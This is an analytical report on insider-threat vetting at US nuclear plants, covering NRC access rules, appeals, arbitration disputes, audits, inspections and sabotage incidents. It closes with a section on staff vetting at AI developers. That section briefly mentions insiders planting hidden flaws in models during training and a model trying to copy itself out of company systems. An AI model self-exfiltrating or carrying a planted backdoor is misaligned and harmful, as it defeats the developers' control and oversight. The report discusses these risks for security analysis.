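Section 73.120 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, already allows a lighter program for qualifying plants licensed under Part 53. The June 2026 proposal would open it to other plants that can show they have no achievable target set, meaning nothing an attacker could disable to cause a serious release of radiation. The table compares the lighter program with the main one.

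| Control | Section 73.56 now | Section 73.56 as proposed | Section 73.120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation training | Examination, then yearly refresher | No change announced | No examination or refresher specified |
| Yearly review | By the supervisor, for everyone | By the supervisor, only for workers they seldom see | By the reviewing official, for everyone |
| Credit recheck | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical job functions | None | No interval specified |
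| FBI recheck | Every 5 years, or 3 for critical job functions | Less often for plants in a federal monitoring program | Every 10 years |

Workers at a plant under section 73.120 must still report worrying conduct, and the plant must observe them in person or by video. The NRC would accept brief guidance, modeled on the Department of Homeland Security's "If you see something, say something" campaign, in place of a course and an examination.

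The argument for this program is that an insider at such a plant could not cause a large release. If that is true, it makes little sense to demand as much effort as at a large reactor. The lighter program also keeps the parts that take the least effort, the duty to report and a single official who decides. But its justification depends on the plant's analysis being correct. If the analysis missed a way to cause a release, the plant would have weakened its monitoring of the people best placed to find it.

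## Refusal, appeal and information shared between operators

Other plants can learn of a reviewing official's decision against a worker. Under the current rule in the eCFR, what they see depends on whether the official denied access, unfavorably terminated it or administratively withdrew it.

### What each decision puts on the record

| Decision | When an official uses it | What other licensees see | Right to a review |
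|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | The record does not show that an applicant is trustworthy and reliable | A denial | Yes |
| Unfavorable termination | Someone with access loses it for cause | An unfavorable termination | Yes |
| Administrative withdrawal | A check is late, or the licensee is looking into a concern | A temporary withdrawal, which the licensee must erase if the worker is cleared | No |

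A worker who simply finishes a job gets a favorable termination, which does no harm to later applications.

While a withdrawal lasts, the licensee must report it to other licensees but may not describe it to anyone as a denial or an unfavorable termination. If the late check finds no problems, the licensee must immediately remove anything from the worker's records that could link them to the withdrawal. This protection covers delays and inquiries outside the worker's control, so it might not cover someone who keeps missing appointments for a required assessment.

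An administrative withdrawal does less damage to the worker's record, but the worker has fewer rights while it lasts. Section 73.56 sets no limit on its length and gives the worker no right to a review, so a contractor can lose most of a five-week job to an inquiry that ends in their favor.

### Review inside the company

A person whose access is denied or unfavorably terminated can ask for a review under paragraph (l) of the rule if the decision may hurt their employment. The licensee must tell them the grounds, accept any further relevant information and have managers within the company review the evidence impartially and independently.

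Under paragraph (m), the person or a representative, such as a union official or a lawyer, can also request in writing all the information behind the decision, and the licensee must provide it promptly. The licensee may remove private details about other people, including the names of its sources.

The instrument technician who lost access over unexplained visits to a switchgear room, for example, can get the badge records and look for messages in which a supervisor sent him there. If the case rests on a colleague's account of an odd remark, he may receive the remark without the colleague's name. Withholding the name protects people who report, and fewer would report without that protection. But it also makes it hard for the technician to show that the report came from someone with a grudge, unless the crew is so small that he can guess who made it. The reviewer may see the unredacted file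 and should check for a grudge on the technician's behalf.

The rule sets no deadline for the review and gives the worker no right to a hearing or to question witnesses. It does not specify how far removed the reviewer must be from the original decision. A manager from another plant would plausibly be independent, but the reviewing official's own boss would not.

Access stays suspended until the review ends. This makes sense for security, since the plant already has a reason to doubt the person, but a slow review hurts the worker far more than the company.

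### The shared database

Most of the industry exchanges access records through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). AREVA, the contractor that ran PADS in 2010, described it that year in a news brief, *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing*, as a central database and computer network that all 104 US reactors used. PADS was meant to get workers into plants faster.

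Public descriptions don't list every field in the database, but the rule indicates much of what licensees must share. They must keep data on everyone who has applied for access, including denials, unfavorable terminations, current withdrawals and applications that ended when the applicant withdrew consent. Licensees and any contractors and vendors they have authorized enter the data. The database also helps standardize practice because, according to NEI (2014), companies that sign the system's participation agreement commit to following the industry's access manual.

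If a company learns something new that counts against a worker, it must correct or add to the shared data. The same day, it must also tell the reviewing official at any plant where the worker currently has access, by telephone if the usual system is down. For example, a utility in Ohio might learn that an electrician now working at a plant in Georgia invented two years of employment. It would have to tell the Georgia official that day, and that official would decide what to do. If the electrician is between jobs, the information stays in the shared records until they apply somewhere.

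The database may not cover every plant. Rennhack (2022), the administrator of a nuclear workers' forum, claimed in a post there titled *FFD...PAD* that the utilities Entergy and NextEra did not use it. A forum post is weak evidence, and both companies have a duty to share the information either way. But if the claim is true, some records reach other operators more slowly.

At least in 2010, NRC inspectors had no direct access to the database. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) found that they had to ask licensees to run searches for them, so they could not look for unusual patterns before arriving at a plant. One inspector described looking over an employee's shoulder to verify what the licensee had presented. Most of the inspectors interviewed thought direct access would help, and the audit recommended that the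 agency obtain it.

### How one refusal affects a career

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*, a person refused access at one plant can apply to another, but every licensee can see the denial. The next plant must also repeat the full initial checks, and a plant with other qualified applicants has little reason to do that for someone already refused.

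The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which represents many plant employees, considers the effect close to permanent. In IBEW's *Unescorted Access Changes Threaten to Leave Nuclear Workers at Risk*, a union official in Illinois called the loss of access "essentially a career-ender". The union has an interest in describing the effect strongly, and there appears to be no public figure for how many refused workers later gain access to another plant. Still, a reactor operator, whose skills have few uses elsewhere, would understandably fear losing access more than an ordinary dismissal.

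Licensees must keep their files on a denial for at least five years, or until any related legal proceedings end if that is later. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed cutting the five years to three. The shorter period may not help refused workers much, because a separate paragraph covers shared data and sets no retention period. If the shared entry outlasted the file, a worker who applied again after four years could find the denial still in the database, with no documents left to explain or contest it. The NRC's discussion of the proposal mentions no change to the review rights.

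### Exelon and the electricians' union

Many plant employees work under a union contract that lets them take a dispute with their employer to an arbitrator, a private person whom both sides accept and whose decision binds them. Companies and unions have fought for years over whether an arbitrator may overturn an access decision.

The NRC's original position favored the unions. When it wrote the 1991 rule, it did not want plants to abandon review procedures already in their union contracts. It also thought that a person wrongly denied access could sue in state or federal court, according to a correction to the Seventh Circuit's decision in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15* (2012).

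The 2009 rewrite added a requirement for an internal management review. Exelon, which then ran several plants in Illinois, argued that this review was now the only one allowed. In its test case, Exelon had fired two employees, one for failing a drug and alcohol test and lying about substance abuse, and the other for lying about alcohol abuse. It had also revoked their access, saying the lies showed they could not be trusted. Both filed grievances. Before an arbitrator could hear them, Exelon asked a federal court to rule that no arbitrator could restore access.

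This mattered because union members could win a grievance and still be unable to return to work without access to the plant, according to *IBEW Nuclear Plant Workers Win Court Case* (2012) in the union's newspaper, The Electrical Worker.

The trial court sided with Exelon, but the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit reversed the ruling on March 29, 2012. According to Justia's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012), a summary of the decision, the judges found the new wording ambiguous and concluded that the NRC would not "flip-flop on an important, longstanding, and controversial policy" without clearly announcing it. The internal review was therefore a minimum that a union contract could add to.

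Exelon asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused. Judge Richard Posner (2012), in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, agreed with the refusal but called the result disturbing. He thought the law left a "strange and dangerous" void, because either a company or a private arbitrator made the final decision on access, with no role for the government. By contrast, an employee of a defense contractor who loses a government clearance can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

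Posner worried most that arbitrators split the difference. If an arbitrator always favors one side, the other side will stop hiring them, so arbitrators have a reason to give both parties something. In labor cases they often reinstate the worker without back pay, on the condition that the next offense means dismissal. Posner feared that such a compromise could put an addict who had lied about the addiction back inside a plant. He admitted that arbitrators also want a reputation for competence, and that a study of investment disputes had found no tendency to split the difference, but he doubted that the finding applied to labor cases.

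He suggested that the NRC or Congress create a government review of access decisions that both companies and workers could use. Alternatively, the NRC could let arbitrators restore access only when the worker was right in every respect.

Later rulings extended the union's victory. In October 2015, a court sent disputes over fitness-for-duty decisions to arbitration in *Exelon Generation Company LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*. BNSK Law Blog's *Revocation of Required Security Clearance Does Not Change Nature of Discharge Dispute* describes a case from the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, where an employee reported his own drunk-driving charge, as the rules require. NextEra revoked his access and then fired him. It refused to arbitrate because he no longer had the access his job required, but the Seventh Circuit held that the firing was still subject to arbitration.

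### The NRC's abandoned rule on arbitrators

In January 2013 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to amend the rule so that no third party could overturn a denial. The petition drew more than 300 comments from 212 commenters, according to a later NRC notice. In November 2015 NRC staff recommended an expedited rule making the licensee's decision final. In June 2016 the commissioners chose the normal, slower rulemaking process and told the staff to include a robust appeal process for workers.

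The staff then collected evidence and changed its mind. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019) gives the most useful public figures on reversals, which came from the IBEW:

- over 32 years, 371 people had their access terminated and lost their jobs;
- 46 of them went to arbitration;
- 14 of those 46 returned to work.

The NRC knew of no harm to safety or security from any of the 14 returns. Exelon supplied four further cases in which arbitrators had reversed its officials' decisions, and the NRC knew of no problem with the people reinstated. The NRC staff estimated that a rule would have a net cost of $4.5 million and no significant benefit.

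Exelon did break the rules in one of its cases, when it obeyed an arbitrator's order to remove disqualifying information about a worker from the shared database. Licensees must retain such information, so the NRC cited a violation, though one too minor for a formal notice. An arbitrator can therefore reverse a denial, but the licensee must still keep the record of it in the database. A company in this position could presumably add the arbitrator's finding to the entry, since the rule requires licensees to correct and augment shared data.

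The commissioners agreed, though not unanimously, to end the rulemaking. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third Party Reviews of Access Authorization* (2019), a law firm's account, reports that Commissioner Baran relied on the 1991 position. Commissioner Caputo dissented, pointing to the existing rule's statement that only a licensee may grant unescorted access, which is hard to reconcile with an arbitrator ordering a licensee to grant it. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Staff Recommends Withdrawing Rulemaking Regarding Third Party Arbitration in Access Authorization* (2018) had raised the related question of how the NRC would treat a company that had to reinstate someone it considered untrustworthy. The staff had considered new guidance on appeals but decided that the existing rules were adequate.

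The NRC formally ended its rulemaking on arbitration on August 22, 2019. Arbitrators can therefore still review access decisions where a union contract allows it.

### Who should have the last word

The best argument for leaving the final decision with the company is that arbitrators and reviewing officials answer different questions. In a dispute over a firing, the employer normally has to show that the worker probably did what it alleges, whereas the access rule requires high assurance that the worker is trustworthy. If there is a 30% chance that a reactor operator lied about contacts with a criminal gang, the employer should lose the dispute over the firing, but the plant should still keep the operator out of the control room.

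Unlike an arbitrator, a company also knows its own plant and answers to the NRC for what happens there. An outside hearing may reveal which colleagues reported the worker, and that could discourage others from reporting.

The clean record of the reinstated workers is weak evidence against this argument. Even if each of the 14 had a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm, which would be alarmingly high, there would be an 87% chance that none of them would. The IBEW's figures also came only from its local unions and may be incomplete.

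If a plant refuses ten operators who match the 30% example, about seven will be honest, and each may lose a career. A high standard for access makes many mistaken refusals inevitable, so it is important that an independent reviewer can catch the ones that rest on wrong facts. A manager inside the company may be reluctant to overrule a colleague, and may share the company's annoyance with a worker who complained about safety. Because access stays suspended throughout, an outside review adds no risk until it produces a decision.

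Workers got their jobs back in 14 of the 46 arbitrations (30%), which suggests that some internal decisions did not hold up under outside review. The rate does not apply to the other 325 workers, because people with strong cases are more likely to go to arbitration. Some of the 14 may also have been reinstated through the compromises that worried Posner.

The two arguments conflict less if an outside reviewer settles the facts and the licensee judges the risk. An arbitrator could find that a worker never lied, and the official would then have to decide again without considering that allegation. If the facts remained uncertain, the arbitrator could award lost pay or a job outside the protected area without restoring access. This would work better for a permanent employee than for a contractor, who has no other job at the company to move to.

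Workers without a union have no arbitrator and must usually choose between the internal review and a lawsuit. The government review that Posner proposed would cover them. The IBEW's figures imply only one or two arbitrations a year, so a small panel could handle the existing disputes, though a free appeal open to every contractor would attract many more.

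## Audits, inspections and the record of incidents

Workers who lose access can challenge the decision, but nobody appeals when a reviewing official lets in the wrong person, so that mistake usually stays hidden until somebody checks the files. The licensee's auditors check them first, then NRC inspectors. The audit rules described here are in force, but in June 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing them. The inspection program changed on July 1, 2026.

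### How licensees audit their own programs

Paragraph (n) of section 73.56 in the eCFR requires each licensee to have its entire access authorization program audited about every 24 months. The licensee must also consider auditing parts of the program more often if it keeps finding problems, changes its procedures or replaces key staff. The auditors must be independent of the people who run the program, but the licensee chooses and pays them, and they may be its own employees.

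About every 12 months, licensees must audit contractors who do this work off site, because plant staff can't see whether a screening firm in another state actually calls former employers. Contracts must let the licensee arrive unannounced, inspect the firm's records and take copies. An auditor can then call employers listed in a sample of the copied files and ask whether the firm contacted them.

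A firm that screens electricians for a utility may have a financial reason to hurry. USIS, a company that investigated people for government clearances, was paid by the case, so it earned more by finishing faster. In 2014 the US Justice Department accused USIS of submitting at least 665,000 cases without the quality review it had promised. Its parent company gave up at least $30 million in disputed payments to settle the claim in 2015.

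Several licensees often use the same screening firm, and one may rely on another's audit of it. This spares the firm repeated, nearly identical audits, but one careless audit can leave several plants wrongly confident in the firm's screening.

When an audit finds a breach, the licensee must correct it comprehensively. Plants generally do this through their corrective action program, which also handles equipment faults such as a leaking valve. Someone writes a report, staff grade the problem's seriousness and look for its cause, and a manager assigns a fix with a deadline. If an auditor finds that 3 of 60 sampled files contain no evidence that anyone contacted an employer, the licensee must do more than complete those three. If the plant holds 2,000 files, about 100 may have the same fault, and the licensee needs to find them and decide whether those workers should keep their access in the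 meantime.

### What NRC inspectors checked, and how they grade it

Until July 2026 the NRC had a separate inspection for vetting. NRC's *Access Authorization* (2023), the procedure used from January 2024, had inspectors review the licensee's rules and a sample of its decisions, especially those in which an official had to weigh adverse information. They looked for workers who had kept their access after failing to report an arrest, or had kept or regained it after a positive drug or alcohol test. They also checked how often the plant referred people for evaluation for reasons other than suspected alcohol abuse. That rate roughly indicates whether behavioral observation works. If a plant with 1,000 workers has had no such referral in three years, its workers are probably not reporting much.

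The procedure also closed a loophole in the employment check by barring inspectors from accepting a licensee's "best effort" with one former employer as an excuse for a file that was thin overall. Inspectors also had to verify that supervisors carried out their yearly reviews, but the procedure gave no guidance on how to judge the quality of those reviews.

The main limit was time. The NRC planned for about 24 hours of inspection at each plant every three years. Suppose an inspector spends 12 of those hours reading 48 files, at 15 minutes each. If 5% of the plant's files have a skipped check, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95^48, or about 91%. If only 1% do, the chance is about 38%. Such an inspection will probably find skipped checks if they are common, but it can easily miss them if they are rare, and even one may matter.

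The NRC grades most findings by significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. The licensee normally deals with a green finding through its corrective action program, while more serious findings bring further inspections. Deliberate violations can go through a separate enforcement process, in which the NRC can bar individuals from nuclear work and fine a company more than $300,000 per violation per day.

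According to the NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the public website shows only whether a security finding is green or greater-than-green. The NRC withholds further details because they could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot tell whether a finding involved a badly run vetting program or a broken camera.

Total findings are no more informative. In 2015 the NRC carried out 205 routine security inspections at commercial reactors and made 108 findings, 107 of them of very low significance, according to RadWaste Monitor. The NRC's annual security report for 2025 lists 64 findings, 48% fewer than in 2024, but a lapse in government funding interrupted inspections that year, so the drop could mean that plants improved or that inspectors looked less.

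### Peach Bottom and Dresden

Two published cases concern behavioral observation, which failed at each plant because people did not report what they knew.

In March 2007 a former security manager told the NRC that guards at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. The NRC passed the allegation to the plant's operator, Exelon, which replied that it could not confirm it. Meanwhile, a guard had filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they were on standby in case of an attack. The NRC learned of the videos in September from a New York television station, and its inspectors then confirmed the problem.

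The guards had a duty to report each other, and their supervisors had a duty to act, but the program had not worked. Exelon ended its contract with the security firm, Wackenhut, and took over the guard force. In January 2009 the NRC proposed a fine of $65,000, roughly two hours of revenue for a large reactor. The lost contract and the extra inspections were probably much stronger incentives. The NRC at first relied on the company to investigate itself, and the case counts against that approach.

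In the second case, a senior reactor operator at Exelon's Dresden plant in Illinois robbed an armored car in May 2012. He was licensed to direct work in the control room and had passed the extra checks for critical job functions. The NRC later found that at least one colleague had known of the plan and not reported it. Under a 2013 order, Exelon agreed to strengthen its observation program, including its guidance on conduct away from the plant.

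A man who plans an armed robbery for money might also take money to disable an alarm. Rechecking his criminal record could not have revealed a crime he had not yet committed. Only the people he talked to could have warned the plant, and the one most likely to know had his own reasons not to report him.

Failures in the checks before entry are harder to document from public records. The false identities and wrong immigration statuses that investigators found in 2002 and 2017 are among the clearest examples.

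### Fewer inspection hours since July 2026

In February 2026, the NRC's staff proposed replacing eight of the eleven routine security inspection procedures, including the ones for access authorization and fitness for duty, with two new procedures that would cover the most important parts of all eight. The commissioners approved the proposal in April, in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and the new program took effect on July 1. Unlike the June proposal on access authorization, it needed no change to the regulations.

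The table compares planned inspection hours per plant per year. The earlier figures come from the NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), and the current ones come from the NRC's inspection manual.

| Inspection | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The eight retired procedures, or the two that replaced them | 116 | 80 |
| Force-on-force exercises (mock attacks) | 131 | 60 |
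| Cybersecurity | 35 | 21 |
| Control of nuclear material | 5 | As needed |
| Total | 287 | 161 |

Total inspection hours have fallen by 44%, and more than half of the cut came from the mock attacks. The time spent inspecting vetting may fall little or not at all. Inspectors from the NRC's regional offices now spend 64 hours a year at each plant on an inspection called Security Performance. Under the staff's plan, they would choose at least four samples a year from eight areas, including access authorization. If they rotated evenly, they would inspect vetting every second year for about 16 hours, an average of eight hours a year, as before.

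But inspectors don't have to rotate evenly through the areas. NRC staff acknowledged that inspectors might no longer visit some areas at regular intervals and might miss violations in areas they consider lower-risk. Vetting could easily become one of those areas, because a bad file is harder to notice than a broken fence. Inspectors stationed at each plant carry out the other new inspection, NRC's *Security Operations* (2026), which covers daily security work and equipment.

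According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, the agency concluded from 25 years of experience that inspectors should assess a plant's security as a whole instead of working through a list of separate requirements. This has some merit, since an inspector who already suspects a problem with one screening contractor can now spend more time on it. The commissioners also told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but with fewer inspections a decline may take longer to notice.

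Cybersecurity inspections now take place every three years instead of every two. NRC staff explained that plants' compliance had improved after the first inspections. In June 2026 the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that two rounds of these inspections since 2022 had identified hundreds of deficiencies, and it stressed the need for continued oversight. Cybersecurity is relevant to insider risk because network administrators hold critical job functions. The Inspector General's last published audit of access authorization itself appears to be from 2010. It found that inspectors could not search the industry's shared database themselves.

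The NRC has also lost experienced staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's fiscal 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people. The article covers the whole agency and does not give the number of inspectors who left.

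### Longer gaps between audits, and what the revision would save

The NRC is inspecting less, and its June 2026 proposal would also let licensees audit less often. A licensee would audit its own program about every 36 months instead of 24, and its off-site contractors about every 24 months instead of 12. The NRC would still require more frequent audits of contractors because licensees can't easily observe their work. It argues that licensees would still have to review their programs periodically and that its own inspections would continue.

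A fault would go unaudited for an average of 18 months instead of 12 in a licensee's own program, and 12 months instead of 6 at a contractor. If a screening firm that handles 2,000 applicants a year stopped calling employers, it would process about 2,000 faulty files before the next audit, compared with about 1,000 now.

The proposed cut in record retention from five years to three would add to the problem. If an audit ran a few months late, the licensee could already have destroyed some of the files the auditors needed. A licensee could avoid this by keeping files until the next audit is complete.

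The NRC estimates that the whole revision would save $561 million over 30 years at a 7% discount rate, or $1.01 billion at a 3% rate. The annualized savings are about $45 million to $52 million, or roughly half a million dollars per operating reactor. The industry would receive about 99% of the savings. The estimate also covers drug testing, fatigue reports, guards and spent fuel storage, so it doesn't show how much licensees would save on vetting.

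These savings would be worthwhile only if the changes added almost no risk. If a successful attack cost $100 billion, which is less than the official estimates for the Fukushima accident, an added chance of 1 in 2,000 a year across the entire US fleet would cancel the savings. No record of past incidents could show a change that small.

The best-known critic is Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argued that the aim was simply to let owners spend less on security. The group's main objections are that:

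- guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did;
- owners could replace their armed responders with local police, who might arrive late and lack the training.

The group welcomed stricter protection for certain nuclear fuels that could be useful for weapons.

None of these objections concerns vetting. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) argues that the agency has almost completely undone the improvements it made after the 2001 attacks, but it mentions vetting only as something that two campaigners asked the NRC to improve that year. The proposed changes to identity checks, credit rechecks and audits have therefore received much less public criticism than the changes to guards, although the two are connected, because a plant with no armed responders on site has fewer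 people to notice or stop an insider.

### Four cases from the record

In the spring of 1979, two trainee operators at the Surry plant in Virginia poured a caustic chemical over 62 of the 64 new fuel assemblies in storage. The fuel had not yet been in a reactor, so no radiation escaped. The trainees had authorized access to the building and said they wanted to expose poor security and safety at the plant. A jury convicted both, and each received a two-year prison sentence.

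Surry's managers had chosen these men for training, but no federal rule required the full set of checks until 1991. Those checks might not have stopped the men, who had a grievance about the plant but no obvious record of crime or debt. A colleague might have heard them complain, but the law now protects complaints about safety. The useful warning signs would have been interest in the fuel building outside their training, or talk of proving a point. In 1980 Congress made it a federal crime to intentionally damage a nuclear plant or its fuel.

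Sharif Mobley, a US citizen from New Jersey, worked as a laborer for contractors at several plants between 2002 and 2008, including Salem and Hope Creek in his home state. He passed the required background checks, the last of them in 2008, and then moved to Yemen. Yemeni forces seized him in early 2010 in an operation against suspected members of al-Qaeda. Yemeni authorities accused him of killing a guard that March while trying to escape from a hospital. His lawyers deny that he was involved in terrorism, and there is no public evidence that he harmed or planned to harm a plant.

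This makes his case hard to classify. He may have become an extremist only after leaving the industry, in which case the checks missed nothing. But according to accounts published after his arrest, he had called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and warned them to look out if a holy war came. If so, they had heard something worth reporting, because a threat against colleagues is different from a religious belief. For most of that time the regulation assigned observation to supervisors and managers, though the NRC's post-2001 orders had added further measures. The 2009 rewrite, which came before the case became public, made observation everyone's duty.

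In the fall of 2012, workers at San Onofre in California found engine coolant in the oil of an emergency diesel generator. The plant needs these generators to cool the reactor if it loses outside power. Southern California Edison, the operator, told the NRC that its investigation had found evidence of possible tampering. The reactor had been idle since January because of damaged steam generator tubes, so there was no immediate danger.

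If this was deliberate, the person responsible had probably passed the checks, since few others could get near the generator. Edison had announced about 730 job cuts that August, giving many workers a recent reason for anger that no check made years earlier could have detected. The public record doesn't establish whether it was sabotage or who was responsible. Edison retired the plant's reactors in June 2013 for other reasons, and the access rule was not changed after the incident.

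On August 5, 2014, someone at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor opened a valve and drained about 65,000 liters of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down. No radiation escaped, but repairs cost more than €100 million and kept the reactor offline until December.

In Belgium the government, not the operator, decides who may hold the clearance that such work requires. The saboteur got past that system and seems to have known which valve to open. Investigators also learned that Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor's technician who had passed the checks and worked at Doel until 2012, had gone to fight in Syria. He left nearly two years before the sabotage, and they did not connect him to it.

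Afterwards the operator, Electrabel, installed more cameras and stopped people from entering some sensitive areas alone. Both measures work even when the company has wrongly trusted someone. They also make it easier to identify a culprit later, which would have helped here, because the authorities have never publicly named one. Unless that person has left the industry, they may still have access to a nuclear plant.

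### What so few incidents can show

No insider is known to have caused a release of radiation by sabotaging a US plant. This record is some evidence that the program works, but weaker evidence than it sounds. If such an attack happened somewhere in the fleet once every 35 years on average under the present system, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing none in the 35 years since the 1991 rule. Even if the average were one every 12 years, the chance would be about 5%.

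The record also doesn't show how much of the safety comes from vetting, which could have prevented several attacks or none. Few people want to sabotage a reactor, and those who do must get past guards, alarms, locked doors and backup equipment. US plants had no such release before 1991 either.

Some of the missing information can never be recovered. There is no record of people who decide not to apply because of the fingerprint check. The records do include people refused for lying about a conviction, but nobody can tell whether they would have done any harm. If sabotage looks like poor maintenance, the plant may record it as poor maintenance. The coolant in a generator's oil at San Onofre was nearly such a case, since coolant can also get there through a leak or a careless mistake.

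In the known cases, people who had passed a plant's checks, or the government's in Belgium, did serious damage, so a clean file is not proof of loyalty. In the US cases where a motive is known or plausible, it seems to have developed or become visible on the job. That favors continuing observation over a deeper initial investigation, but four cases chosen because they became famous are a poor basis for estimating by how much.

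Mock attacks can test a plant's armed guards, but vetting has no comparable test. According to Lyman, by 1998 the NRC had staged mock attacks at 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of those 57, guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown, even though the plants had strengthened their security in advance. This 47% failure rate could not have been inferred from the absence of real attacks.

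Licensees could also test vetting, much as they test drug laboratories with disguised samples. With an employer's help, a licensee could submit a fictitious applicant who has hidden a dismissal and see whether the screening firm finds it. If the firm missed 6 of 20, the licensee would have a measured failure rate, which an audit of paperwork cannot provide. The test would not show whether the people who pass are loyal.

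The FBI rechecks offer another measure at almost no cost, because a licensee can compare the arrests on the FBI record with those that workers reported themselves. If a recheck of 1,000 workers found 20 arrests and the workers had reported only 12, self-reporting would have missed 40% of the arrests on the FBI record. The NRC could collect these figures from every plant and publish the total without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

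## How AI developers vet staff now, and what has been proposed

Section 73.56 prescribes the checks a nuclear licensee must make on its employees, but no US regulation does this for AI developers. Each company decides whom to screen, how thoroughly, and how much to reveal. In 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, and prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder. A government letter also led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign employees' access to two models.

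### What an insider could take or damage

| Target | What an insider could do | Why the company might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copy the finished model | Someone whose job involves the weights moves large files anyway |
| Training methods | Write them down or remember them | The useful part may fit on a few pages |
| Unreleased models | Use them, or let an outsider use them | The use looks like ordinary work |
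| Safeguards | Weaken them, or plant a hidden flaw during training | The change may look like a routine edit |
| Plans and infrastructure designs | Copy documents or record meetings | Many employees see some of this material |

Weights are the easiest of these to guard by technical means, because the files are so large. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), they can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with unthrottled access. An insider could send out 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same transfer would take about six months, long enough for someone to notice. Even with that cap, it would take under a second to send out a ten-page note on how the company trained the model.

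An insider could misuse an unreleased model without copying it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the models that companies use internally, lists several kinds that the public never sees. They include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing, and versions that developers deliberately train to be as dangerous as possible to measure the risk. Vetting employees also doesn't address the possibility that a model could itself become an insider threat, for example by trying to copy itself out of the company's systems.

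Sabotage matters more than theft at a nuclear plant, but an AI developer has to worry about both. Theft is harder to undo than sabotage because a company can't recall stolen copies of its weights.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the computing systems that train its AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the charges did not concern model weights.

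Around June 2022 he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office.

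According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google worked out what he had uploaded only after he resigned in late December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload. Using an account on Google's own cloud service may have helped him avoid detection.

The legal outcome is still unsettled:

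- In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government.
- On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, at the time of the thefts, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.
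- On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.
- On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected.

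The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. How much harm he did is also in dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

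A deeper investigation when Google hired Ding would probably not have helped. He had been there for about three years when the uploads began, and nothing in the public record suggests that a check in 2019 would have found a problem. The warning signs came later and were all at work: he hid an outside job, repeatedly uploaded documents to a private account, and had his badge used by someone else. At least one coworker, the intern, knew about the badge.

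The sentence is also a weak deterrent for someone who hopes to found a company worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The chance of being caught before leaving the country is more likely to deter them, and that chance depends on the employer.

### The recorder at OpenAI

In the newest case, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on October 9, 2026. He is a Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, not with theft. No plea had been reported by mid-October, and he is presumed innocent.

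According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder on September 30 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but security cameras showed him near it on several dates.

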